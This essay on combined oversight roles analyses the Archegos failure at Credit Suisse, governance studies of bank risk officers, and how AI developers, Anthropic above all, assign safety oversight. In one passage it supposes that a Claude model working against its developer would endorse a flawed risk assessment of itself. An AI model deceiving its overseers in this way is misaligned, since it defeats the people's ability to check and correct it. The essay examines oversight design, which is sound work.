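Credit Suisse's two checks on Archegos were less independent than they seemed, because the credit department relied on the business's risk team, whose work it was checking. The department's system showed a client's total holdings but not individual positions, so it had to ask the risk team to run special tests. It also asked repeatedly how much more Archegos would owe under the bank's standard deposit rules, and didn't recall ever getting an answer. In February 2021 software engineers calculated that the rules used for Archegos's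 other account would require another $3 billion. They gave the figure to the head of the risk team, who seems not to have shared it with the credit department.

The two teams also had the same reason to doubt the figure that showed Archegos over its limit by a factor of ten. In January 2020 the bank had changed how it estimated losses from a client's default, and early errors in the new figures led both teams to discount them. In the model, this kind of dependence lowers the 84% towards 60%.

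The head of the business's risk team also had a business role. The previous head died unexpectedly in early 2020, and the bank replaced him with a sales executive who had looked after Archegos for several years and had never worked in risk. He remained Archegos's main contact. In August 2020 he asked the credit department to judge Archegos by a milder simulated crash, and the department agreed. In February he objected that the $1 billion demand was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Inexperience may explain some of this, but his arguments are also what one would expect from someone whose job had been to keep the client happy.

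The Basel Committee sees benefits in moving staff between business and risk, but says that second-line risk managers shouldn't oversee activities they used to run or helped to approve. It doesn't apply that advice to risk teams inside the business, where Credit Suisse had the conflict.

Another dual role removed a check that the bank's structure should have provided. Credit Suisse booked the Archegos swaps through a British subsidiary with its own limits and risk chief. In October 2020 the exposure was about twice what the subsidiary normally accepted for a client with Archegos's credit rating. The credit department asked the subsidiary to allow the higher exposure for a few weeks. The subsidiary's risk chief agreed, and approved an extension in November. The same person was also risk chief of the whole investment bank and co-chaired the committee that had just discussed Archegos.

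The Credit Suisse report criticizes dual-hatting most directly in its footnote on this arrangement. Two senior officers could have examined the risk separately, but the bank had one officer with two titles. The investigators also thought the subsidiary had too little information to see the danger. A separate British risk chief would probably have read the same reassuring email from the credit department. Splitting the post would have helped more if the second officer had also had better data.

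The arrangement also involved self-review. The investment bank's risk chief approved the temporary increases and, in February 2021, a higher limit on losses from default, and was then responsible for telling the group risk chief that Archegos was dangerous. The Basel Committee describes a similar problem when a risk chief sits on a committee that approves loans, because the chief may later have to criticise a loan they approved. Some banks therefore give their risk chief only the power to veto. The Paul, Weiss account does not show that embarrassment kept this officer quiet, but the question would not have arisen if the officer had held only a veto.

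Dual roles on the business side caused a simpler failure. The two co-heads of the division that served hedge funds each had a second job, one in American share sales and the other in European equities. Neither believed that he supervised American swap clients such as Archegos. A committee where they had discussed risk with the head of their risk team stopped meeting in 2020. For more than a year, both received a weekly report that named Archegos, but both later said they had not been familiar with the client.

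### Whether the merger caused the loss

The timing is evidence that the merger was not the original cause. Credit Suisse first relaxed its terms for Archegos in 2017 and cut the swap deposits in 2019, and the limit breaches began in spring 2020. Experienced risk staff were also leaving before the merger. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk function in 2019, 37 had gone by the end of March 2021, most of them involuntarily, and internal promotions filled about 80% of the vacancies. Warner had run risk as a separate function before mid-2020, so the merger didn't bring in a new risk chief with a friendlier attitude to the business.

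The merger may still have contributed to the loss, because most of the dangerous growth came later. Archegos's holdings at the bank rose from $9.5 billion in September 2020 to about $21 billion the following March. A stronger response in the autumn could have prevented much of the loss, and a chief running two departments has less time to ask about the bank's largest exposures.

Still, the warnings stopped with the investment bank's risk chief, one level below the merged post. If the group had kept separate chiefs for risk and compliance, that officer would have had the same reasons for not calling the group's risk chief. The investigators said that several senior managers had too many jobs and named two whose attention may have suffered, the investment bank's risk chief and the London co-head. The merger of risk and compliance is not among their main findings or recommendations. They concluded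 that the bank had an adequate control structure that its people failed to use.

A separate compliance chief probably wouldn't have raised the alarm instead. Compliance managers sat on the committee that discussed Archegos, so the department had a way to learn about the breaches. But compliance officers mostly look for broken laws and misconduct, and few would feel qualified to challenge a credit decision. A second route to the board adds very little if the person responsible for using it is looking for other problems. For example, if the risk officer raises a problem like this 60% of the time and the compliance officer 5%, it would reach the board 62% of the time with direct lines for both, against 60% with the risk officer alone.

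When the bank's compliance department was separate from risk, it had also twice raised concerns about this client and then given way. In 2015 compliance staff pushed a reluctant business unit to review whether Hwang's record threatened the bank's reputation. The unit passed on material that Archegos had supplied, nobody checked it, and risk, compliance and legal all signed off. In 2018 compliance raised concerns again, then dropped them without an in-depth review.

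The case for separate posts would be stronger if both departments could have judged the problem. In the AI example, a risk officer would care that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, while a compliance officer would care that an employee had broken the company's release rule. Either could take the exception to the board for their own reason. Merging risk and compliance would therefore harm that company more than it seems to have harmed Credit Suisse.

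Archegos is therefore weak evidence against combining risk and compliance at the top of a bank, and the April 2021 split adds little to it. The bank needed to show quickly that something had changed, and it divided the post within weeks of the default, more than three months before Paul, Weiss reported. One bank can't show the average effect of a combined post, which requires statistical studies of many bank risk officers. Archegos does show how several managers in a row, none of whom seems to have meant to hide anything, can keep a large and well-documented risk from the people at the top.

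### Regulators' conclusions and the bank's new rules

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, announced in July 2023 that Credit Suisse had seriously and systematically violated financial market law in its business with Archegos. UBS had taken over the failing bank that spring, so FINMA ordered UBS to make the corrections. FINMA's judgement was harsher than that of Paul, Weiss, which found no fraudulent or illegal conduct by the staff involved. Both can be right, because Swiss law requires a bank to be organised so that it can identify and limit its risks, and a bank can break that law without any employee acting dishonestly. FINMA's finding concerned how Credit Suisse managed the risk from one client, and it doesn't establish that merging risk and compliance was unlawful or caused the loss.

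British and American regulators focused on the Credit Suisse division that served hedge funds, sharply criticising how the bank ran it and the lack of oversight of the risk booked in London, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net. The British regulator found that the division's London executives had met their legal responsibilities by signing a service agreement with their American colleagues. Such an agreement gives each side a reason to assume that the other is overseeing the risk.

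The bank did more than split Warner's job. By July 2021 it required a second person to review every breach of a limit. It was also introducing a rule for breaches of the limit on losses from default, or temporary increases in it, above $10 million. If staff didn't fix a breach within five days, the executive board would be told, and then the board's risk committee. The chair of that committee would also be told when business managers appealed past a risk officer to a more senior risk manager.

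With automatic reporting, the boss no longer decides what to report, so *s* no longer matters for anything the rule covers. Under a five-day rule, top management would have heard about Archegos in the spring of 2020, before the merger and almost a year before the default. The rule would have worked just as well whether one officer or two ran risk and compliance.

In October 2020 Credit Suisse's internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches of credit limits. Most were caused by market movements and had been open for 100 days on average. The rest were caused by new trades and had been open for 47. The auditors gave the credit department's oversight a C− and blamed the lack of deadlines. They had their own route to the board, which had asked for more audits after the Malachite loss, and their warning reached the board five months before Archegos defaulted. The bank told the credit department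 to act promptly, but the department had not finished the work when Archegos collapsed. If the board had received a notice of every breach, it would have needed someone to identify the one that was about to lose the bank billions.

Automatic reporting also covers only problems that cross a measurable threshold. An AI company could require that any failed safety test go to the board within five days, and no manager could then hold back the result. But the credit analyst's most useful warning in September 2020 was that the people running the first line of defence were no longer up to the job. No threshold would trigger a report of that, or of an engineer's suspicion that a safety test was badly designed. The engineer still needs someone to tell, and another route if that person is part of the problem.

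## What statistical studies find about combined roles

Researchers compare many companies over several years to see which oversight structures are associated with fewer losses, lawsuits or fines, because one bank's failure can't show which structure usually works better.

Four statistical studies are relevant to combined roles, but none compares companies that merged risk and compliance with companies that kept them separate. Three are about the rank, pay and reporting lines of risk officers at banks and mortgage lenders. Only the fourth is about a combined role, that of legal chiefs who also serve as corporate secretaries, and its results mostly favour combination.

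### Risk officers with rank and pay

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether American banks with stronger risk departments lose less on their worst days. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From annual reports and other filings, they scored each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

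- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether the risk chief was an executive officer
- whether the risk chief was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk chief's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

They then combined the six into a single index. Their main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank it was 4.7%.

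Banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk in the next, after allowing for size, profits, bad loans and other differences. A rise of one standard deviation in the score, roughly the gap between an average bank and a fairly strong one, was associated with tail risk about 5% lower in the simplest comparison and about 13% lower when each bank was compared with itself over time. The 13% difference is equivalent to an average fall on a bad day of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%. Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. In ordinary years the score had no relationship with share returns, as one would expect if a risk department is useful mainly for preventing rare, large losses.

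The index provides only a little evidence about combined posts. Ellul and Yerramilli define a chief risk officer as an official who works exclusively on company-wide risk, so a finance chief who also handled risk would presumably not count. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. The differences in scores by the time of the crisis therefore came mostly from the risk chief's rank and pay and the board committee's work.

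The researchers also tested which part of the index mattered. During the crisis, higher relative pay for the risk chief was associated with higher profits, while an experienced and active board committee was associated with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. When each bank was compared only with itself over the full period, neither part was significantly related to tail risk on its own. The results therefore support having both a senior risk chief and an attentive board, which a company could do even if the risk chief held a second post in compliance.

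The pay data are also rough. Companies must publish pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the risk chief was among them in only about 20% of cases. For the others, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth executive. If a bank had no risk chief, they used the finance chief's pay where they could. These substitutions probably make banks with weak risk departments look stronger than they were, and so hide part of any real effect.

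Research on American subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers, has also looked at pay. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) found fewer defaults at lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. High pay may have given the risk manager more authority, or attracted a better one. Lenders that already cared about bad loans may also have paid their risk managers more, in which case raising the risk manager's pay at a careless lender would achieve little.

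Keys and colleagues mainly found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. They did not test rules about who may hold which post, but the finding is a reason to doubt that outside supervision can easily replace a lender's own caution.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

In the simple model of escalation, giving one officer a direct line to the board helped about as much as adding a second officer who reported to the same boss. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) provides some evidence on reporting lines from real banks. It uses 2006 data on 372 US banks and measures their shareholder returns from July 2007 to December 2008. It has details of the chief risk officer's reporting line for only 85 of the banks, most of them large.

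The 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their value. Banks whose risk chief reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than otherwise similar banks, and banks whose risk chief reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Return on equity, a measure of profit, followed the same pattern.

These differences are very large, but they come from only 13 banks, seven with a reporting line to the board and six with one to the chief executive. If one of the seven had beaten its peers by 70 points for some unrelated reason, such as having avoided mortgages in a bad region, it would have raised the group's average by 10 points. The results were similar with different controls, measures and periods, but those checks reuse the same 13 banks, so they can't rule out a coincidence among them.

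Access alone also doesn't easily explain the result for chief executives. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy. A risk chief who reports to the chief executive is closer to the board, so if access were what mattered, the six banks with this arrangement should have done better than the other 72, but they did worse. Perhaps chief executives who kept risk under their own control wanted to take more of it, or the six banks had something else in common.

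A seat on the executive board made no measurable difference to returns. Having a risk committee didn't help on its own either. Banks whose committee rarely met did worse than banks without one, and the estimates imply that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank to do as well as one without. The average was about four. A committee that seldom meets may satisfy a requirement without doing much of the work, like the NHS Guardians who had the title but no time set aside for the role.

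Aebi and colleagues suggest that the chief executive and the risk chief should rank equally and both report to the board, but they accept that this could reduce profits in normal times. A risk chief who had persuaded a bank to give up profitable mortgages in 2005 would have seemed to be hurting the business for two years. If the study had covered only those years, it might have found that banks with weaker risk chiefs performed better.

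### Legal chiefs who are also corporate secretaries

A corporate secretary prepares the board's agenda and papers, records its decisions and passes information between directors and staff. In the United States, the chief legal officer usually also does this job. A lawyer in both posts knows the company's legal problems and can bring them to the board early, but is also responsible for managing them and can leave an embarrassing one off the agenda. In 2007 the SEC accused Nancy Heinen, who had held both posts at Apple, of falsifying documents to hide the backdating of executives' share options. She settled and agreed to pay $2.2 million.

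Aier, Hopkins and Shirley, in *Independent or Informed?*, tested which effect is stronger. They studied 3,741 listed US companies from 2003 to 2019, excluding financial firms and utilities. The same person held both posts in 81% of company-years (one company observed for one year).

In an average year, 9% of companies with the combined post faced a shareholder lawsuit, compared with 13% of other companies, and 25% had a recorded regulatory violation, compared with 36%. But the companies with the combined post were smaller and younger, and large companies attract more lawsuits and inspections. Aier and colleagues therefore ran several tests to make the comparison fairer.

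| Test of the combined post | Chance of a shareholder lawsuit | Chance of a regulatory violation | Size of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, adjusted for size, industry and other factors | 3.2 points lower | 2.0 points lower, not significant | Lower, weakly significant |
| Only companies matched on similar characteristics | 5.0 points lower | 0.8 points lower, not significant | Lower, not significant |
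| Companies that combined the posts, in the next three years | 5.7 points higher, not significant | 15.1 points lower | Lower |
| Companies that separated the posts, in the next three years | 1.4 points higher, not significant | 0.4 points lower, not significant | No clear change |

The tests differ on which outcome improves. Comparisons between companies show fewer lawsuits under the combined post but no clear fall in violations. Companies that switched to the combined post had fewer violations but no fewer lawsuits. If the combined post reduced legal risk generally, both outcomes should improve in both tests. Only 105 companies combined the posts and 57 separated them, so a few unusual companies could strongly affect the last two rows. However, no test found significantly more legal trouble under the combined post, which is evidence against it doing serious harm.

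Aier and colleagues conclude that the combined post helps only when the board is independent, but their data don't establish this. At companies where the share of outside directors was above the industry's median, the chance of a lawsuit was 3.4 points lower with the combined post, a statistically significant difference. At the other companies it was 2.6 points lower, which was not significant. The margin of error on each figure is more than three points in either direction, so the two groups may not differ at all. The conclusion is still plausible, because outside directors are better placed to question a lawyer's account of the lawyer's own work.

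The comparison group is a bigger problem for using the study to defend combined posts in general. Most companies without a joint legal chief and secretary still combined the secretary's job with another. About a quarter gave it to the finance chief, and others gave it to a more junior lawyer or the treasurer. Only 17% had a secretary with no other title. The study therefore mostly compares one combination with others, and suggests that if the secretary is going to have a second job, law is a good choice.

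The secretary's post isn't a compliance post either, because it doesn't require a lawyer to investigate the company or report it to the government. It does give the lawyer regular contact with directors, so in the hospital example, a general counsel who became secretary could tell the board about the $4 million of overbilling sooner. A separate compliance officer could still press for disclosure.

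The study does suggest that well-informed people with routine access to the board are useful, but a company can arrange such access in other ways. It could let the compliance chief attend every board meeting, or make the compliance chief the secretary. The second arrangement is rare, occurring in 65 of the 25,661 company-years.

Aier and colleagues ran a similar test on finance chiefs who were also secretaries. Their companies were 1.5 percentage points less likely to issue a *restatement*, a correction to published accounts. The difference came entirely from minor corrections, with no significant change in serious ones or in cases involving fraud. The companies may have made fewer small mistakes or admitted fewer of them. A finance chief has a large say in whether a small error needs correcting, and when the same person also prepares the board's papers, directors are less likely to hear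 about uncorrected errors.

Research on the seniority of legal chiefs, which Aier and colleagues review, is just as mixed. Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) found fewer compliance and monitoring breaches at companies with a legal chief in top management. Other researchers found that companies with highly paid legal chiefs used more aggressive accounting but stopped short of misreporting. Executives who needed the legal chief's approval to trade the company's shares made smaller profits from trading on inside knowledge, a result that is easier to interpret because it concerns a specific power. A right to refuse, which a company can give to any officer, may matter more than the officer's pay or title.

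### When companies choose their own structure

In all of these studies, the companies or their boards decided who held which post. Well-run companies may prefer certain structures, so their good results may come from being well run rather than from the structure.

Suppose there are 100 well-run companies, of which 10% break a rule each year, and 100 badly run ones, of which 30% do. Combining two posts has no effect on violations in either group, but 80 of the well-run companies and 40 of the badly run ones have combined them. Among the 120 companies with combined posts, 8 well-run and 12 badly run ones break a rule, a rate of 17%. Among the 80 with separate posts, 2 well-run and 18 badly run ones do, a rate of 25%. A researcher who can't see which companies are well run would wrongly conclude that combining the posts prevents violations.

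Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, such as size and industry, but management quality is hard to measure. The data on corporate secretaries show signs of this problem. Companies that had paid more in past penalties were less likely to have the combined post, perhaps because they had separated the roles after getting into trouble, or perhaps because regulators had more reason to watch them.

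The same distortion would be stronger in US healthcare. The inspector general requires companies that settle fraud cases to separate compliance from legal, so the companies with separate posts would include many past offenders. A simple comparison could then make separation look harmful even if it worked well.

Selection can also make a good structure look better than it is. Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that a cautious bank might both take few risks and hire a strong risk chief, who would then get credit for the bank's caution. Alternatively, a bank that planned to take large risks might hire a strong risk chief to manage them, which would make the chief look less effective. To see which was more common, they looked at banks that had suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Those banks had weaker risk departments in later years and didn't strengthen them more than other banks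 did. This fits the idea that banks have lasting habits, and that cautious ones choose both low risk and strong oversight.

The researchers' strongest answer to this objection uses changes at other banks. For each bank, they calculated how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk departments between 1998 and 2000. They argued that this figure would predict the strength of the bank's own risk department in later years, because similar banks tend to change together, but that the other banks' changes would not otherwise affect how much risk the bank took. Using only the part of each bank's risk department score that this figure predicted, they still found lower tail risk at banks with stronger risk departments.

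The weak point is the claim that peers' changes had no separate influence on a bank's tail risk. In 1999 Congress relaxed some limits on the businesses banks could enter. Banks of similar size probably responded in similar ways, by strengthening their risk departments and entering new businesses. Those businesses could have changed the banks' tail risk whatever their risk chiefs did. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk departments reduce risk and that banks' preferences shape both the strength of the departments and the level of risk, and they say these two effects are very difficult to separate.

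Studies of lawsuits and violations also count only the misconduct that someone discovered. An independent compliance chief who finds and reports a hospital's false claims adds a violation to the record, while a conflicted one who stays quiet adds nothing until an investigator finds them. Over a few years, the hospital with the better officer could look worse. Share prices avoid part of this problem because a bank can't hide a large loss for long. The banking studies are therefore more convincing on outcomes, although they provide less evidence about combined posts.

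### A study that could measure the effect

The most useful evidence would come from a rule that forced companies to separate two posts. Suppose a regulator orders all investment advisers to give their compliance chief no other job from January 2028. Before the rule, 12 in every 100 advisers with a dual-hatted compliance chief break the law each year. Afterwards, 8 do. Among advisers that had already separated the posts, the rate falls from 10 to 9, perhaps because markets were calmer. The dual-hatted group's rate would probably have fallen by one anyway, so the estimated effect of the rule is three fewer advisers breaking the law per 100, not four.

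Comparing changes in two groups of firms works only if the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if one contains mostly large firms. A rule that applied only to advisers with more than 50 employees would allow a closer comparison, between firms with 48 employees and firms with 53. Researchers would have to check that firms weren't avoiding the rule by holding their staff at 50. They would also need a measure of violations that doesn't depend on the compliance chief's own reports, such as inspections of randomly chosen firms.

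Advice is less useful than a binding rule for studying the effects of separating roles. The US inspector general's 2023 guidance on separating legal and compliance is voluntary, so the hospitals that follow it are probably the ones that already took compliance seriously. The German ruling on works council chairs who serve as data protection officers is more useful because it applied even to companies that were happy with the arrangement. A researcher could compare data leaks at companies that had to replace their officer with leaks at companies that didn't. But a new, more independent officer might report more leaks, so an increase would be hard to interpret.

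Laboratory experiments on auditors avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who gets which role, but only a rule change would assign roles this way in real jobs. If 10% of companies break a rule each year and separating the roles cuts this to 8%, a study of such a change would need about 3,200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The best-known AI developers are so few that, even if a law forced half of them to separate their safety posts, a comparison of their records could detect only a very large effect.

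## Who holds the safety oversight posts at AI companies

The main source on how the leading AI developers divide safety oversight is each company's frontier safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

### Six jobs at five companies

"Not stated" in this table means that the framework doesn't assign the job publicly. Someone inside the company may still do it.

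| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI (now part of SpaceX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edition described | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Changes the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership approves | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
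| Tests models | In-house specialists, sometimes outsiders | In-house staff, sometimes outsiders | In-house staff, sometimes outsiders | In-house staff, sometimes outsiders | In-house staff |
| Approves release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | A company governance body | A leadership team | Not stated |
| Interprets the policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, on whether a model has reached a danger threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
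| Receives complaints | Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one other executive; a director if the complaint is about the officer | A company channel; recipients not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Government agencies, for imminent threats; internal recipient not stated |
| Gives the board assurance | Yearly outside review, of procedure only; recipient not stated | Board safety committee oversees decisions; independent auditor not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

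Anthropic's column describes version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest when it updated its policy page on December 2. The other four columns describe 2025 editions, and some of their details may be out of date because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026.

In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025), Google DeepMind said that its chief operating officer co-chaired the council that reviews its work for safety and responsibility, and that a co-founder who was also its chief AGI scientist led a second council on risks from very advanced AI. Both leaders therefore combined an oversight role with a senior role in the business. On a council, though, other members can disagree with the chair before the decision, and the chair knows that they have seen the evidence.

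Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), research and product teams review the risk that remains after safeguards, and reviewers from other fields join them "as needed". A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more work. In the terms of the three lines model, the first line always reviews the model, but the second line takes part only when someone, who may well be in the first line, thinks it necessary.

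xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns a "risk owner" to each major danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model. Owning a risk is first-line work. The framework doesn't identify anyone who checks the owners.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has published far more about its arrangements, which makes them easier to criticise. It promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, from September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research institute. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer's duties include:

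- proposing updates to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models
- checking major contracts against the policy
- overseeing how the company implements the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone has broken the policy
- making judgement calls about what the policy means.

This resembles the opening example, in which an employee wrote a rule, approved an exception to it and then received the complaint. Suppose the policy is unclear about whether a small model update needs new biological-weapons tests. The officer decides that it doesn't and approves the release, and an engineer reports this as a mistake. The officer, who interpreted the unclear wording and may have proposed it, can now receive the report. Anthropic has added several safeguards for this situation, but the policy doesn't require the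 officer to step aside when a complaint concerns their own decision.

The policy doesn't name the officer or restrict what other jobs the officer may hold. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who was also chief technology officer. Both men were therefore responsible for limiting work they also helped to lead.

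Combining the roles has advantages. A chief science officer is much more likely than a lawyer to ask how the testers counted the questions a model refused to answer. Research staff have to take the officer seriously, and the officer learns early which models are in training. The disadvantages are divided loyalty and lack of time. Drafting, explaining and defending a risk assessment is a large job even when staff do most of it. The risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 was 186 pages long. When Kaplan took over, Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work, which suggests it didn't expect him to do it all himself.

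Banking supervisors want a chief risk officer to have direct access to the board, and they want the board to approve any dismissal. Anthropic's policy gives its officer neither protection. It doesn't specify who appoints or removes the officer, or whom the officer reports to.

### How Anthropic approves a release

Anthropic publishes a *risk report* every three to six months, covering its public models and its most worrying internal ones. In-house experts assess the dangers and write a draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the comments and decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may do next. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust only afterwards.

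So the board normally learns of a decision after two executives have made it. It also receives the criticism of that decision, and directors can read objections in the words of the people who raised them. This is an improvement on Credit Suisse, where warnings grew milder at each level. However, the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two executives. Both apparently have to approve, which would give the officer a veto, but the officer would be using it against the head of the company.

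There is one exception to this order of events. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies in major part on the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors already sell similar ones. The extra check applies where a company is most likely to fool itself, since almost any release looks harmless compared with a careless rival's. But "major" is open to interpretation, and interpreting the policy is the officer's job.

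The risk reports also involve some self-review. Anthropic sometimes begins using a powerful model internally between two reports, and it must then explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The officer approves deployment decisions and then, with the chief executive, approves the report in which the company assesses them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains another unusual review. The chapter on whether Anthropic's Claude models might work against the company includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may find gaps in an argument that people miss, but one that was working against the company would have every reason to call the argument convincing, so its review can't count as an independent opinion.

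### Why interpretation matters so much

At an AI company, interpreting a policy can determine whether a safeguard applies at all, because model testing is too immature to show clearly when a model has become dangerous.

Anthropic (2026), explaining why it had rewritten the policy, admitted that its danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

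Anthropic has since changed how it defines the automated research threshold. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice its previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Readers had asked what happens if progress stays steady but would have slowed without AI. If human researchers were running out of easy ideas and would make half as much progress each year as before without AI tools, but kept up the old pace with them, AI would have doubled their speed. Under the July 2026 wording, the company would still not have crossed the threshold.

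Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration, whereas a steady trend could simply continue. That is a fair argument, but the definition also affects oversight. If a model crosses the threshold and the company removes important information from the public version of its risk report, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full version. The chief executive and the officer propose the definition, and the officer interprets it, so both influence whether outsiders must check their work. However, the board had to approve the change after consulting the Trust.

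In November 2026 Anthropic activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item that cites the Financial Times. If that part is the automated research threshold, the policy now requires outside review of any heavily redacted report.

### The checks on the officer

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed staff to report breaches anonymously to the officer. Under version 3.4, the recipients they can choose from must include at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. In early 2026 the company also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

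Version 3.4 does not require the director who hears the complaint to be independent of management. The second executive could be the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who approves risk reports together with the officer. The director could also be Amodei, who sits on the board, or his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists the executive and board roles of both. Anthropic could close this gap by naming an outside director to hear the complaint.

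As another safeguard, the company must tell the board every quarter about reports of possible breaches, no matter who received them or whether investigators rejected them. It must tell the board promptly if a report proves correct and involves a serious safety risk. Like the automatic rule that Credit Suisse adopted after Archegos, this requirement doesn't let managers decide that a complaint isn't worth mentioning. But the person who writes the quarterly summary can still describe a complaint as trivial, and if an engineer complains the day after an update, the board might not hear of it for three months.

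Anthropic must also share the complete risk report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had to share the report with all staff with ordinary clearance, who now receive a lightly redacted version. The company said it was growing and some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The complete report still reaches far more people than two executives, and any of them can object if the public version hides something important. However, they are all employees, and their complaints go through the same channels.

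About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that experts wrote a report, that colleagues commented and that the right two people signed it, but does not judge whether the conclusion was correct, because the policy explicitly limits the review to procedure. For the model that answered 38 questions out of 100, the reviewer would confirm that the test was completed and the sign-off was proper.

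### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is the most unusual of these checks. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect and can remove a majority of the board. Since April 2026, outside reviewers of risk reports have also needed the Trust's approval, and the Trust can demand an outside review even when the policy doesn't require one. The second power matters more, because the trustees can get a review they want even if the officer interprets a threshold narrowly.

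Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have experience in testing dangerous AI abilities and not to depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy does not bar the Responsible Scaling Officer from having one. Both known holders of the post are co-founders, and Anthropic's co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Executives at technology companies normally own shares, but Anthropic regards financial independence as necessary for outside reviewers and not for the officer.

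The Trust's practical power is harder to establish. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concludes in his close reading *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic recently announced a new trustee, Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Bernanke knows a great deal about institutions under pressure and about banks that deceived themselves about their risks. To judge a biological-weapons test, he and the other trustees would need expert help, which they can get by calling in reviewers.

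The trustees also have no routine vote on releases. They receive regular briefings and see a risk report after the two executives have approved it. On November 30, 2026, the chief executive announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy had not obviously required a pause, but it leaves the company free to stop whenever it thinks fit. The pause is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up some business for safety, but because it is voluntary, they can end it whenever they want.

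### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

When Anthropic published the second version of the policy in October 2024, it reviewed the policy's first year and reported four occasions when it had not fully met its own requirements.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | It extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the test tasks named in the policy for autonomous abilities, without updating the policy | It removed the ambiguity in the policy |
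| Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability | It began to track such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale | It noted in the policy that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence |

The company concluded that all four posed minimal risk, which is easy to accept for the late tests. The extra three days let staff produce better results.

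The missing techniques are more worrying. One of them, *best-of-N*, gives the model several attempts at a question and counts the best one. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question correctly 20% of the time. Testers who ask once will usually record a failure, but someone who asks ten times and can recognise a good answer has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one. A test without this technique can therefore make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic disclosed the limitation in its internal report, but thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models.

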